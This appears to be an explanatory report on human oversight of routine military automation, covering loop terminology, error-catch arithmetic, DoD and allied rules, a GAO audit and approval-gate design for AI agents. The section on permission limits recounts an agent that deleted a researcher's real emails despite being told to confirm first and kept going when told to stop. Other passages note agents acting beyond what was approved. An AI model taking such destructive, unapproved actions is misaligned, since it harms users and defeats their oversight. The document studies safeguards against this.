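# Human oversight of automated military workflows: approval, monitoring and error-catching in routine tasks

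## What human oversight means in routine military work

Human oversight of automation is how people stay responsible for work that a machine does. A person may approve an action before it happens, watch the machine as it runs, check the results later, or take over when something goes wrong. Much of the public argument about oversight in armed forces concerns weapons, but a good deal of the work they give to software is office and workshop work, such as ranking ship repairs, monitoring machinery, updating purchase records, chasing missing timesheets and drafting reports. These are routine workflows, meaning repeated tasks with known steps.

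In February 2026, FedTech's *WEST 2026* (2026) reported that the US Navy was piloting AI tools for uses including maintenance forecasting and decision support, but had not fully integrated them into its training cycles or material readiness processes. The chief of naval operations, Adm. Daryl Caudle, said he was "not satisfied" with the progress and wanted it to go faster.

When people worry that such software will make mistakes, officials often answer that a human will be "in the loop", or at least "on the loop". These phrases leave open what that person does all day and what happens to the work if they fail to do it.

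### What happens if the person does nothing?

That last point makes a good test. Suppose the responsible person is tired, busy elsewhere or asleep, and does nothing at all.

With a **human in the loop**, the system cannot carry out an action until a person approves it. With a **human on the loop**, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in, so the action goes ahead if the watcher does nothing. With a **human over the loop**, a person sets the limits and reviews results in bulk, so actions go ahead without anyone in a position to stop them individually. If that person does not do the review, badly set limits stay in force and errors stay in the records.

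Neglect is easier to notice when a person must approve work than when they only monitor it. An approver who neglects the job creates a backlog that people complain about, while neglected monitoring has no visible effect, at least until a missed error matters.

The test establishes only what happens by default, when the person does nothing. An approver who clicks "yes" on every item without reading it is still in the loop, because nothing moves without the click, but provides about as much protection as having no approver. Being in the loop also doesn't mean that the person can see enough, knows enough or has enough time to judge each item.

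### Where the phrase comes from

The idea of a person in the loop began in engineering. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people and computers could work together to control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Engineers at the time used "supervisory control" to mean that a computer runs the device for short periods under restricted conditions, while a person monitors it remotely and occasionally operates it directly or reprograms it. In one laboratory system at MIT, an operator could teach an arm to take a nut off a bolt, start the sequence with a button, and take back control by pulling on the control stick or pressing "stop". Information went from the arm to the operator and instructions went back, so the operator was part of a literal loop.

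Aviation added a second meaning to the loop metaphor. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) traces the metaphor through this literature and separates a loop of control from a loop of information. When aviation researchers in the 1990s worried about people "out of the loop", they mainly meant people who no longer knew what the automation was doing. Everyday usage is also about information, since a colleague kept in the loop gets the emails but isn't normally expected to act on them. "On the loop" came into use as automation grew in military, aviation and vehicle systems. According to Wilson and colleagues, the term usually indicates that a human could intervene but need not.

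In the weapons debate, the terms describe who commands the use of force. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons into those that select targets and deliver force only on a human command (in the loop), those that do so under an operator who can override them (on the loop), and those that need no human input (out of the loop). It also counted an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that the weapon was in effect out of the loop. That classification depends on how well people supervise the weapon, and the same test can be applied to automated work in a supply office. The weapons rules themselves, including the autonomous weapons directive of the US Department of Defense (DoD, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), cover force and not paperwork.

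Machine learning uses the phrase in yet another sense, where the human labels examples or corrects outputs so that the model improves. Wilson and colleagues accept that this is a real loop but point out that nobody designed it to provide oversight. A sailor who flags a bad summary may help the next version of the model, but flagging the summary doesn't remove it from the log.

A listener can take "human in the loop" as a promise of a veto when the speaker means only that someone gets the information or trains the model. AFCEA's *3D Tasks Are Optimal for Artificial Intelligence Application* reported that Jennifer Edgin, then the Navy's acting deputy chief for information warfare, spoke at a 2026 conference panel of having "the human in the loop" so that sailors could bring a system back to the centre line if it strayed. By the do-nothing test, that is a human on the loop, because the system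 is already moving and keeps straying if nobody corrects it.

Wilson and colleagues would rather drop the "loop" metaphor for decision systems. Information reaches such a system from many places, and the decision doesn't routinely travel back to them, so there is no loop. Worse, they argue, the phrase invites "humanwashing", in which mentioning a human makes a product look safe without anyone having to show that the human has any effect. They seem right that the process isn't a loop, but officials and policies still use the phrase, so readers need a way to interpret it. One question the paper recommends to designers is whether the machine acts unless halted or needs a positive instruction, which is the same test in other words.

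### Kinds of automation and their errors

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Automation* (2003) defines automation as a device or system that independently accomplishes a function a human formerly carried out. Both a script that copies numbers between two databases and an AI system that plans its own steps fit this definition, but they go wrong in different ways, so a check that suits one may be useless for the other.

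**Fixed-rule automation** applies its rules the same way every time. A U.S. Navy account from 2021 describes a bot that processed about 60 records of household-goods moves a day and was projected to save 375 working hours a year. Errors occur when a rule doesn't fit the case. If someone changes the layout of a form, such a bot may enter the wrong figure on every record until a person changes the rule. Because the error repeats in the same way, a person who finds it on one record will know more or less where to find the others.

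Software has to pass cases that fit no rule to a person. AI.mil's *Business Process Transformation Mission* (2020) describes a platform for Army financial managers that resolved mismatched transactions but left complex ones for people to handle. A list of such cases is called an exception queue. The plan was to add a machine-learning model that would learn to resolve the unmatched transactions as well. If that works, fewer cases will reach a person, and a wrong match by the model may never enter the queue.

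The Navy and Army bots are a form of robotic process automation (RPA), scripts that work through ordinary office software much as a clerk would. *Robotic Process Automation (RPA) Security* (2023), a guide from the US General Services Administration (GSA), distinguishes **attended bots**, which need human intervention and run on a named custodian's credentials, from **unattended bots**, which run without it under their own "non-person entity" accounts. In February 2026, the Navy's supply command moved some of its bots from attended to unattended operation. Until then, according to the U.S. Navy, staff had to log in, watch for requests by email and drag datasets into the software by hand. Now a program reads the email, extracts the data and starts the job. One of the command's automations can update nearly 10,000 purchase requisitions a day.

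An unattended bot may make the same errors as an attended one, but nobody is at the screen who might notice something odd. Instead, the system sends a report to whoever made the request, and these reports also serve as an audit record. The loss of oversight is smaller than it may seem, because a user who starts an attended bot approves the whole run rather than each record, so several hundred wrong entries could already pass with one click.

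**Predictive models** estimate what will happen from past data. The Navy has deployed one at sea as part of ERM v4, a machinery-monitoring system. The War Zone's *Destroyer Has Become First U.S. Navy Ship To Deploy Artificial Intelligence System* quotes the hope that crews will be able to use such tools to learn what a ship needs before its readiness drops. These models can raise false alarms or miss failures. Neither error shows that the software is faulty, as a broken rule would, because a model that is right 95 times in 100 is wrong five times even when it works as designed.

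A language model's wrong answers read as smoothly as its correct ones. In February 2026, Navy lieutenants Greenbaum and Freschi argued in *Optimizing Reactor Plant Maintenance* for using small language models aboard nuclear-powered ships to search manuals and repair histories. They also warned that large models can return incorrect or misleading answers, "with potentially catastrophic consequences" in a propulsion plant.

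An **AI agent** is software built on a language model that carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools and data. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on keeping prediction, recommendation, decision and execution separate, because an agent can run through all of them without a pause. They use the term "cascade" for a fault that starts in one layer and spreads to others, such as a corrupted document that leads to a wrong action. For example, an agent might misread a part number, check stock for the wrong part, order it and close the repair request. A reviewer who looks only at the order will find nothing wrong, because the agent carried out every step after the first correctly. Military examples are still tentative. Air University's *Inaugural Marine Corps AI Fellowship Advances Workforce Applications* mentions a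 corporal in a battalion maintenance facility who is looking to build a language-model tool with an "agentic shell" for maintenance paperwork.

### How routine work differs from weapons use

Paperwork takes up a lot of the time in routine military work. Greenbaum and Freschi write that a sailor repairing one noisy coolant pump spends hours on old logs and manuals, several more on the quality-control package, and several more on work authorisations and safety protocols. Personnel offices have paperwork of their own, and Burch (2025), in *NSWC Panama City civilians develop first comptroller robotic process automation*, reports that four staff at a Navy research centre built a bot for missing and unapproved payroll time. For report drafting, Babick, in *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027*, wants software that condenses a ship's logs, so that the executive officer (the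 second in command) need not read two hundred pages to spot a link between two departments' problems. He adds that the tool must show its sources, because otherwise the officer cannot tell whether the summary has missed something important.

Routine military work differs from weapons use first in volume. An operator who authorises a strike makes one grave decision, while a supply office makes thousands of minor ones. Most errors in this work have small consequences, such as a requisition with an outdated status or a timesheet returned to its owner, so nobody would spend ten minutes of an officer's time checking each decision. The reason for automating the work is to save labour. AFCEA's *U.S. Navy* (2026) describes a departmental memo that promotes generative AI and announces a challenge to recognise the greatest measurable time savings. The article gives no corresponding count of errors.

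Small errors can also add up, or surface too late for anyone to trace them. Naval Surface Force, U.S. Pacific Fleet describes a similar pattern in a case that involved no software error. Delays over spare parts looked like isolated nuisances to the crews of several ships, and only the combined data revealed a systemic supply shortfall.

Routine items have low stakes on average, but some have much higher stakes. Repair paperwork, for example, covers tag-out, the procedure that keeps equipment shut down while people work on it. A mistake there can injure someone the same day. A sensible oversight scheme would separate such items before deciding how lightly to check the rest.

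### LOOKOUT AI and the 1,000-job example

*Navy Lieutenant Recognized for Innovative AI Maintenance Tool 'LOOKOUT AI'* (Mercer, 2026) describes a program for ranking ship repairs that Lt. Jonathan Shepherd built in under six weeks at the headquarters of the Atlantic surface force, which has 77 ships. The program uses a large language model to go through the Current Ship's Maintenance Projects, a ship's list of maintenance jobs, and applies a scoring rubric specific to the class of ship. It moves high-priority jobs to the top, where commanders and repair centres can see them. Previously this often took extensive manual review. A Navy captain who directs the analytics group there told Mercer that the tool "isn't fully developed yet" but already beats the standard sorting process. The Navy's account gives no error rate and describes no step at which a person checks the ranking.

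Now take an imaginary ship with similar software. It ranks 1,000 repair jobs a month and gets 2% of them wrong, so 20 jobs a month land well away from where an experienced engineer would put them. These numbers are invented, and nothing in them reflects how well LOOKOUT AI performs. A person then checks the list. The catch rate is the share of the software's errors that this check finds, and the errors that remain follow from simple arithmetic:

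errors that escape = items × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

With 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 errors a month, a check that finds half of them would miss 10 a month, or 120 a year. A check that finds 90% would miss two a month, and one that finds none would miss all 20, even if policy requires a human in the loop.

People easily confuse the catch rate with more flattering measures, such as accuracy or the number of jobs reviewed. A reviewer who approves all 1,000 jobs unread is right 980 times, which gives her 98% accuracy but a catch rate of zero. She would also be counted as having reviewed every job. A careful check of the list, at one minute per job, takes nearly 17 hours a month.

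The formula also shows that a low error rate can still produce many errors when volume is high. A bot that updates 10,000 requisitions a day with an error rate of 0.1% (also an invented figure), a twentieth of the ship's, would make ten errors a day, or about 300 in a month if it ran daily.

The formula counts every error equally, so a misranked paint job matters as much as a misranked fire pump, and it ignores correct rankings that the reviewer wrongly changes. Its terms also may not be independent. If the software improves, people may check it less because it has usually been right (complacency), which loses some of the gain. The 20 errors may not be independent either. A single bad line in the scoring rubric could produce all of them, in which case a reviewer will catch all 20 if they understand one, and none otherwise.

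Errors that escape oversight cause harm in one of two ways. A **commission error** is acting on a wrong automated recommendation, as when the software ranks a healthy valve near the top of the list and the crew takes it apart. The usual explanation is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation over other available evidence. An **omission error** is missing a problem because the automation did not point it out, as when a failing pump is ranked 700th and nobody looks that far down the list. Commission errors tend to be easier to notice, because a technician opens the valve and finds little wrong with it, while the omission error goes unnoticed until the pump stops.

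A ranking also takes effect differently at each end of the list. Near the top, work starts only when somebody orders it, so a person is in the loop. The pump at place 700 stays unrepaired as long as nobody acts, so its ranking takes effect without an order from anyone.

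## What the rules require, and how far they are carried out

Very little of what DoD has written about human control of AI would require anyone to look at the pump in place 700. The strictest rules cover weapons, and the newest cover writing software. A set of principles applies to every AI system in the department, but they don't specify what a repair planner should check or how often.

These documents also differ in how binding they are. DoD officials cannot waive an act of Congress. Directives and instructions are the department's own orders, so it can change them or grant exceptions. A memo may be an order or closer to a statement of intent, depending on who signed it and how they worded it, and a playbook is only advice. These differences have mattered more since January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a board that can waive requirements that don't come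 from statute.

### Acts of Congress

In its annual defence authorization acts, Congress has dealt more with who supervises AI models than with who checks their output. The act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, provides for a cross-functional team to assess and oversee AI models. Such a team might one day set a test that a repair-ranking tool has to pass, but creating the team doesn't require a person to take part in the ranking. The contested AI provision was about trade. According to Mondaq's *AI Accountability And Governance In Focus*, the Senate kept an amendment that would make chipmakers serve domestic customers before selling advanced chips abroad, despite objections from the White House's lead adviser on AI.

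### Directives and instructions

The best-known rule on human control is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. Its 2023 edition requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This does not necessarily mean approving every shot. The directive binds the whole department, but it applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not cover a timesheet bot or a ranking program.

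One of its provisions would still be worth copying. A weapon must complete an engagement within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. This is a safe default by the do-nothing test, because the weapon stops if the operator doesn't respond. No equivalent DoD-wide rule requires a purchasing agent to stop when a part number looks odd.

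The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) is the strongest rule that reaches routine work. DoD's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, approved the instruction on 31 August, and it took effect on 8 September. It applies to every part of the department and to business systems of any price. Software that DoD still funds as research or as a prototype is exempt until it enters acquisition or operational use. A ranking tool that a lieutenant put together in six weeks would therefore fall under the instruction by the time a fleet relied on it.

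The instruction requires DoD components, at a minimum, to have a person review and approve any AI-generated change to security- or safety-critical functions. AI-written code counts as "unverified input" and must undergo the same or similar review and security testing as human-written code. Developers remain fully accountable for it. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, took this to mean that personnel could be "on the hook" if things go badly.

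The approval requirement, though, covers the program's code and not its output. Suppose a coding assistant rewrites the part of a ranking program that deals with fire pumps. Someone has to approve that change, but if the approved program then ranks a failing pump 700th, the instruction doesn't require anyone to approve the ranking. A code reviewer might have caught the error if a faulty line of code caused it, but not if the language model misread a badly written job description.

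Another paragraph of the instruction deals more directly with output. For each AI-enabled capability, components must identify the risks of the particular use, define measurable performance benchmarks, verify before deployment that the system meets them, and ensure that monitoring against them continues during operation. This is a form of human-over-the-loop control, and it is the closest any of these documents comes to requiring DoD to know a system's error rate. It sets no threshold and doesn't specify who does the monitoring, so software could do it. The benchmarks also cover the AI's performance, not that of the people checking it. On the imaginary ship with 1,000 jobs a month, a perfectly run benchmark would show 98% accuracy every month whether the human check had found all 20 errors or none.

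Components can apply for exceptions through a web portal. The instruction leaves the details to the portal, so a reader cannot tell from the text how hard it is to get an exception.

There is a little evidence from the Navy on whether code review of this kind works. In GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*, an official at the Navy's surface warfare centre in Dahlgren describes developers as the final authority over every AI recommendation and says they reject about 70% of AI-generated code before production. These reviewers are plainly not approving everything. But the figure is one official's account, and it doesn't measure the share of faults that reviewers catch. Developers may reject code because it is clumsy or doesn't fit the system, and the figure doesn't show how many faults were in the 30% they kept.

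DoD has at least one rule that calls for human approval in an office task. ExecutiveGov describes a DoD instruction on AI in public affairs, under which components should have a plan for staff to oversee and approve generative AI output before using it in material for the public. However, the wording is "should", and each component writes its own plan. The department may have taken this care because mistakes in public material are more visible to the public than an error such as a misranked pump.

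### Principles and memos

In February 2020 the defense secretary adopted five ethical principles requiring AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Responsible" means that personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care and remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI. "Governable" means, among other things, that people can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles apply to payroll bots as well as drones. They are hard to violate because they don't define "appropriate".

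The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, recounts in *Artificial Intelligence* how officials tried to make the principles more concrete. In a May 2021 memo, the deputy secretary reaffirmed them and set out six "tenets" for carrying them out. These cover governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition lifecycle, requirements validation, the wider AI ecosystem and the workforce. The tenet on trust includes "real-time monitoring", measures of the algorithm's confidence and feedback from users. Under a 2022 plan with 64 lines of effort, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) was to write guidance, and the services and agencies were to carry it out with staff and money they found themselves.

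So for five years DoD had a text that favoured monitoring AI in use but carried less force than an instruction. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, told NPR that it was a memo and "not a department instruction", though the department had signalled that people should implement it (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The September 2026 instruction carries more force because it turns a tenet about monitoring into a requirement.

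The AI strategy memo that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January has a different emphasis. It is an order from the secretary to the whole department, and one of three issued that day. According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the three together set an agenda of wartime speed. The memo also covers routine work. Two of its seven priority projects are GenAI.mil, which gives DoD staff access to commercial models, and Enterprise Agents, which is to produce a playbook for using AI agents in office workflows.

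The memo does not require human review. Hegseth lists test and evaluation among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers", and he writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He orders officials to measure deployment speed, cycle time, usage and mission impact, but not to count errors. Future funding decisions are to rest mainly on such metrics. Someone could define "mission impact" so that errors reduce it, but a tool that crews used every day would do well on the other measures even if it occasionally caused a fire pump to be overlooked.

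Two orders in the memo affect the people who check. The first is to make the latest models available within 30 days of public release. A reviewer may spend months learning where one model tends to go wrong, only for the next update to make that knowledge out of date. The verification that the September instruction requires before deployment would presumably have to fit into the same 30 days. The second order concerns the monthly "Barrier Removal Board", which can waive non-statutory requirements. On a plain reading, that covers nearly everything described so far, including the weapons directive and the software instruction. Hegseth didn't repeal the older principles, but he told the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memo.

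There is a decent case for this approach in routine work. The manual process makes errors too, and a tool saves no labour while it waits a year for approval. Where mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo, as with most requisition updates, putting software into use early and fixing it as complaints come in may well be the best way to find its faults. But the memo doesn't distinguish requisition updates from tag-outs, where a fault could electrocute a sailor before anyone reports it.

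In addition to the orders, DoD offers teams advice in *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, a guide on its software site, code.mil. The guide recommends keeping AI output away from classified or controlled information until the team has validated its guardrails for that type of data. It also advises teams that build software on a less restricted network than the one where it will run to follow the stricter network's rules from the start. This advice is sensible and closer to daily work than anything in the strategy memo, but it guards against leaks more than against wrong answers.

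### Britain, NATO and the European Union

The British equivalent is JSP 936, a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI. It applies across defence, not only to weapons, and relies largely on requiring each major part of the ministry to have a senior officer responsible for its use of AI. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports on these officers and describes an outside ethics panel, set up in 2021, that advises and challenges the ministry on how it puts its principles into practice. The officers and the panel give a worried clerk somewhere to raise concerns, but this falls well short of a rule on how to check a list.

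The principles NATO adopted in 2021 are much like the American ones from 2020. They call for clear human responsibility and the ability to switch off a system that does not behave as intended. Member states carry them out as they see fit.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the most detailed text on human oversight, but armed forces can mostly ignore it. It requires providers of high-risk systems, such as some of those used in hiring or policing, to build them so that the people in charge can understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 2 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on a system's purpose, not on how dangerous its task is, so it covers a navy's payroll software as well as its missiles. The requirement on automation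 bias is also modest, because a person can be fully aware of the bias and still approve whatever the system proposes. Civil shipping has more concrete rules on alarms and on who must answer them when nobody is in the engine room.

### What GAO found in October 2026

On 14 October 2026, GAO published its audit of how far DoD had carried out its policy on responsible AI. The auditors looked at the central office and surveyed ten components, asking each about one AI use case. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the components as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, two intelligence agencies, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and the special operations and cyber commands. The use cases included automatic target recognition and agentic AI.

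EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that seven respondents expected continuous monitoring of their system's outputs after deployment, and three didn't know. The person watching an on-the-loop system is the only human safeguard while it runs, so "don't know" is a worrying answer from someone involved in building one. It isn't damning, because some of the projects were at an early stage, as Czyz told NPR in the article that KJZZ carried. The survey also ran from June to August 2025, more than a year before the September 2026 instruction required monitoring, so the same answer would be harder to excuse now.

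In other answers, nine of the ten components said they had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or had begun to, but only seven had taken steps towards oversight activities. Four respondents reported that none of the requirements for their system were aligned with the six tenets. Six offices had identified operational risks, and it is unclear whether the other four had harmless systems or had been careless. According to Bot Mutiny, the Marine Corps told the auditors that it couldn't get responsible-AI tools in its classified environment, and the Air Force complained that it couldn't learn enough about the data and algorithms behind vendors' proprietary models.

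At department level, Military Times reports, 29 of the plan's 64 lines of effort were still incomplete in April 2026, nearly four years after it was published. The CDAO had filled three of the ten posts in its Responsible AI Division by February, and its officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The division's working council, where the services share their experience, didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials attributed this to other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. During that gap, four components had problems they thought the council could have helped with.

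The people in the seven empty posts would have worked on testing methods, monitoring and policy for the whole department. They would not have checked individual repair lists, so filling all ten posts would not immediately catch a misranked pump. The vacancies do harm more gradually, because a ship's office that wants to know how to set a benchmark or monitor a ranking tool has few people to ask.

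DoD accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing needs. It had done neither by 22 October, but the report was then only eight days old. The reorganisation moved the CDAO, which had reported to the deputy secretary, under the research and engineering chief. Some analysts feared that this would reduce its influence, while Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, argues in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it lets the office move much more quickly. Both could be right if the office delivers faster but has less influence.

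GAO warned that its findings from ten cases can't be generalised to the whole department. DoD had counted 378 AI use cases by February 2026 and thought the true number was higher, so the survey covered fewer than 3% of them. Even if GAO had chosen the ten at random, three "don't knows" would be consistent with a true share anywhere between about 7% and 65%. An earlier GAO report notes that DoD is exempt from the inventory of AI uses that civilian agencies have to submit, so outsiders can't easily find out more.

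More cases would not fix every problem with this evidence. The respondents described their own projects, and the auditors didn't test whether the monitoring worked. Most of the examples in the press accounts are close to the battlefield, where oversight tends to get more attention than in a pay office. The survey also didn't measure what share of errors reviewers caught, so a component could have an oversight body, monitor its outputs and align every requirement with the tenets while its reviewers still missed half the errors.

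### Who answers for an error

At a May 2025 hearing, Representative Don Bacon complained that DoD had plenty of senior people but "too little clarity in who is responsible for what", Military Times reports. GAO has similarly recommended that DoD define which organisations handle which parts of its AI work. That recommendation is one of GAO's older ones and is still open, according to ExecutiveGov.

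In the earlier example of the failing pump, the program ranks it 700th, a repair planner accepts the list, and the pump stops at sea. Under the 2020 principles, the planner remains responsible for her use of the AI. But to punish her for dereliction of duty, a military court would need to find that she knew or should have known of her duty, and that she failed in it wilfully, through negligence or through what the law calls culpable inefficiency. Mere ineptitude isn't enough. If she had ten minutes to read 1,000 lines, and nobody had told her to look below the first fifty, it's difficult to see what she neglected.

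The system's owner also has responsibilities under the software instruction. The development team is accountable for the code, and the component must define and monitor the benchmarks. A team that never tested how the program handles vague job descriptions is accountable for that omission. Its accountability is less clear if the fault lies inside a commercial model that it didn't build and can't inspect, which was the Air Force's complaint to GAO. The January strategy memo requires new contract language allowing "any lawful use" of AI services, but it doesn't require terms on who pays for their mistakes.

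Under Navy Regulations, a captain's responsibility for the ship is absolute, and delegating a task doesn't remove that responsibility. An old Army formula makes the commander responsible for everything the unit does or fails to do. The words "fails to do" matter for automation because they cover omission errors. If a crew ignores a problem with a pump, the captain is responsible even though nobody ordered the crew to ignore it.

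The law on government payments divides responsibility for office work more exactly, and did so long before AI. An official who certifies an improper payment is personally liable for the money, but she can get relief if she relied on official records and could not have found the mistake with reasonable diligence. If her agency checks vouchers by statistical sampling, the law also protects her from liability for a voucher that the sample missed, provided she acted in good faith. No comparable law covers most of the other work that DoD is now automating.

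### Does the named person only take the blame?

Critics of human oversight worry that it does little more than produce someone to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher on technology and society, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the passengers, and in her account the human operator of an automated system takes the blame for a crash, which protects the technology and its makers. The planner with 1,000 lines fits this description if nobody has given her the 17 hours a month that a careful check takes, because she then signs the list without catching errors, and her signature only makes it easy to say later who approved it.

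The usual military reply is that commanders have always answered for work they didn't do themselves. A captain who is asleep when a junior officer runs the ship aground will probably lose the command, and few people in the Navy think this unfair. This rule concerns running a unit and is separate from the war-crimes doctrine also called command responsibility. On this view, software is one more subordinate, and the captain who chose to rely on it is responsible for the result.

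This is a good reply as far as captains are concerned. The rule is tolerable because a captain who is responsible for a junior officer can also train him, test him, keep him off the night watch or replace him. Some of these powers carry over to software. A captain can put a second reader on the list, free up the 17 hours, or have the crew walk round the pumps regardless of the program's ranking. But he can't retrain a vendor's model, and what the crew has learned about how it behaves may hold only until the next update. If headquarters requires the tool and counts how often each ship uses it, the captain may not be free to stop using it either, and some of the responsibility ought to move up to headquarters.

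The reply is much weaker in the planner's case. She didn't choose the tool or set her hours, and she can't delay the list by a week. Command responsibility was never meant to make the most junior person in the chain answer for decisions made above her. The critics seem right about her, though mostly wrong about the captain. Before anyone puts her name on the form, they should find out how many minutes she has for each job and whether her superiors would support her if she returned half the list.

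## Approving each action before it happens

An approval gate is a point in a workflow where the software stops until a person approves or rejects the next action. Naming a planner as the approver protects a ship only if the software has to wait for her answer. The protection she adds depends largely on what the software shows her and how many other requests are waiting.

### One gate, step by step

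Suppose an AI agent on the imaginary ship reads a repair request for a fire pump and prepares an order for a new seal. Its proposal has to describe the complete action: the part number, quantity, supplier and account to charge. If the proposal says only "order parts for pump", the planner may approve one thing and get another. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about the permission requests they get from AI agents. One recalled approving an action and then finding that the agent had done something unexpected.

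The planner should also see the original repair request and the pump's parts list, because an agent that has misread a part number will probably get it wrong in its summary too. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a catalogue of design decisions for the software that connects a model to its tools (the "harness"), warns that a model can give a calm reason for a dangerous command. It recommends that the harness show its own warning before the agent's words. On the ship, a fixed rule could check the order against the parts list and, if the part isn't listed, put "not a part for this pump" at the top of the approval request.

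Many approval requests also show a command without explaining what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with AI agents and files, and uninformative approval requests contributed to 31 of them. A request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but a user who approves it allows whatever code the file contains to run. A planner who sees only a stock number and a price has about as little information about what they are approving.

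The person who decides needs both authority and knowledge, and on a ship different people may have them. A supply officer can approve the spending but may not know one seal from another, while the mechanic who does know can't sign the order. If the request goes only to the officer, the budget is checked but the choice of part isn't. The person deciding also needs a useful way to say no. Salerno and colleagues recommend that users be able to distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting the whole approach. Otherwise, an agent that has picked the wrong pump may respond to a "no" by proposing a different seal for the same pump.

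The system then records who approved what, when, and on what information. This record can be wrong in unexpected ways. If several requests are open, the software can match an answer to the wrong one unless each has its own identifier. If the system restarts while a request is open, the closing program may answer "cancel", which the agent treats as a refusal, so the log contains a decision that nobody made. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* therefore requires that the harness never answer a request itself while it runs, and that stopping the agent withdraw every open request.

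In the last step, the system should run only the approved action, run it once, and do so only if the circumstances behind the approval still hold. Four of the five harnesses tested for the catalogue wait indefinitely for an answer. A planner could approve Monday's order on Friday, after someone has already fixed the pump with a spare from another ship. Letting old requests expire would prevent this, but a fire pump would stay broken if the order for its seal expired.

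### Which actions should get a gate

If planners had to approve every action, they would spend their attention on trivial ones, so somebody has to decide which actions need approval. The usual considerations are whether people can undo the action, how much harm an error would do, whom the action affects and whether data leaves the system. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a working example from the company's coding agent, Claude Code. In auto mode, the agent can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project it is working on, because developers can review and reverse those edits. Most other actions go to an automated check, which blocks such things as irreversible deletion, sending internal data outside, and changes to shared systems.

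A ship's office could sort its work in much the same way. Reading the maintenance list and drafting a report would not need prior approval, but orders above a set price, messages to anyone off the ship and any change to a tag-out would.

There is also a case for requiring approval before a repair request is closed, even though closing one is harmless by the usual criteria, since it costs nothing and anyone can reopen the request. An action is reversible in practice only if someone is likely to notice the mistake in time, and a closed request disappears from the list and is easily forgotten.

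The test about data is also harder to apply than it looks. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee, who sells security software to governments for Broadcom, imagines an AI system with access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployments, each properly protected. Someone asks which units will struggle over the next 60 days, and the answer is more sensitive than any of the documents behind it. A gate on outgoing messages therefore has to be based on what each message reveals, regardless of how its sources are marked. In the survey Salerno and colleagues ran after their interviews, 98.1% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. Lee's example suggests they may slightly underestimate the risk of read-only access.

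### Why permission limits must back up the gate

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text given to the model, and nothing in the email account prevented the deletion.

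A permission limit restricts what the agent's account and tools can do, whatever the agent proposes and whoever approves it. If the ordering agent's account can spend no more than $500 a day, careless approvals can cost at most $500 a day in purchases. For the limit to work well, the agent also needs its own account, because an agent that runs on an officer's credentials can do whatever the officer can. The Army plans something similar for a cyber-defence agent in its Project Griffin. According to DefenseScoop, the agent will carry out its responses through "policy enforcement points", such as the tools that already manage the Army's computers, on a network that treats every user and program as a possible intruder.

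Users tend to loosen such limits when they tire of the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some system commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any code. Among the 290 reports about agents and files, 80 involved users who had let the agent approve everything. So the person who answers the requests probably shouldn't also be able to widen the agent's permissions.

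### GenAI.mil and 25,000 sessions a day

DoD launched GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial AI models, in December 2025. In March 2026 it added Agent Designer, a Google tool that lets staff build their own agents by describing what they need in ordinary language. According to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*, all three million personnel could use the tool, "with absolutely no coding experience needed", and share their agents with colleagues for immediate use.

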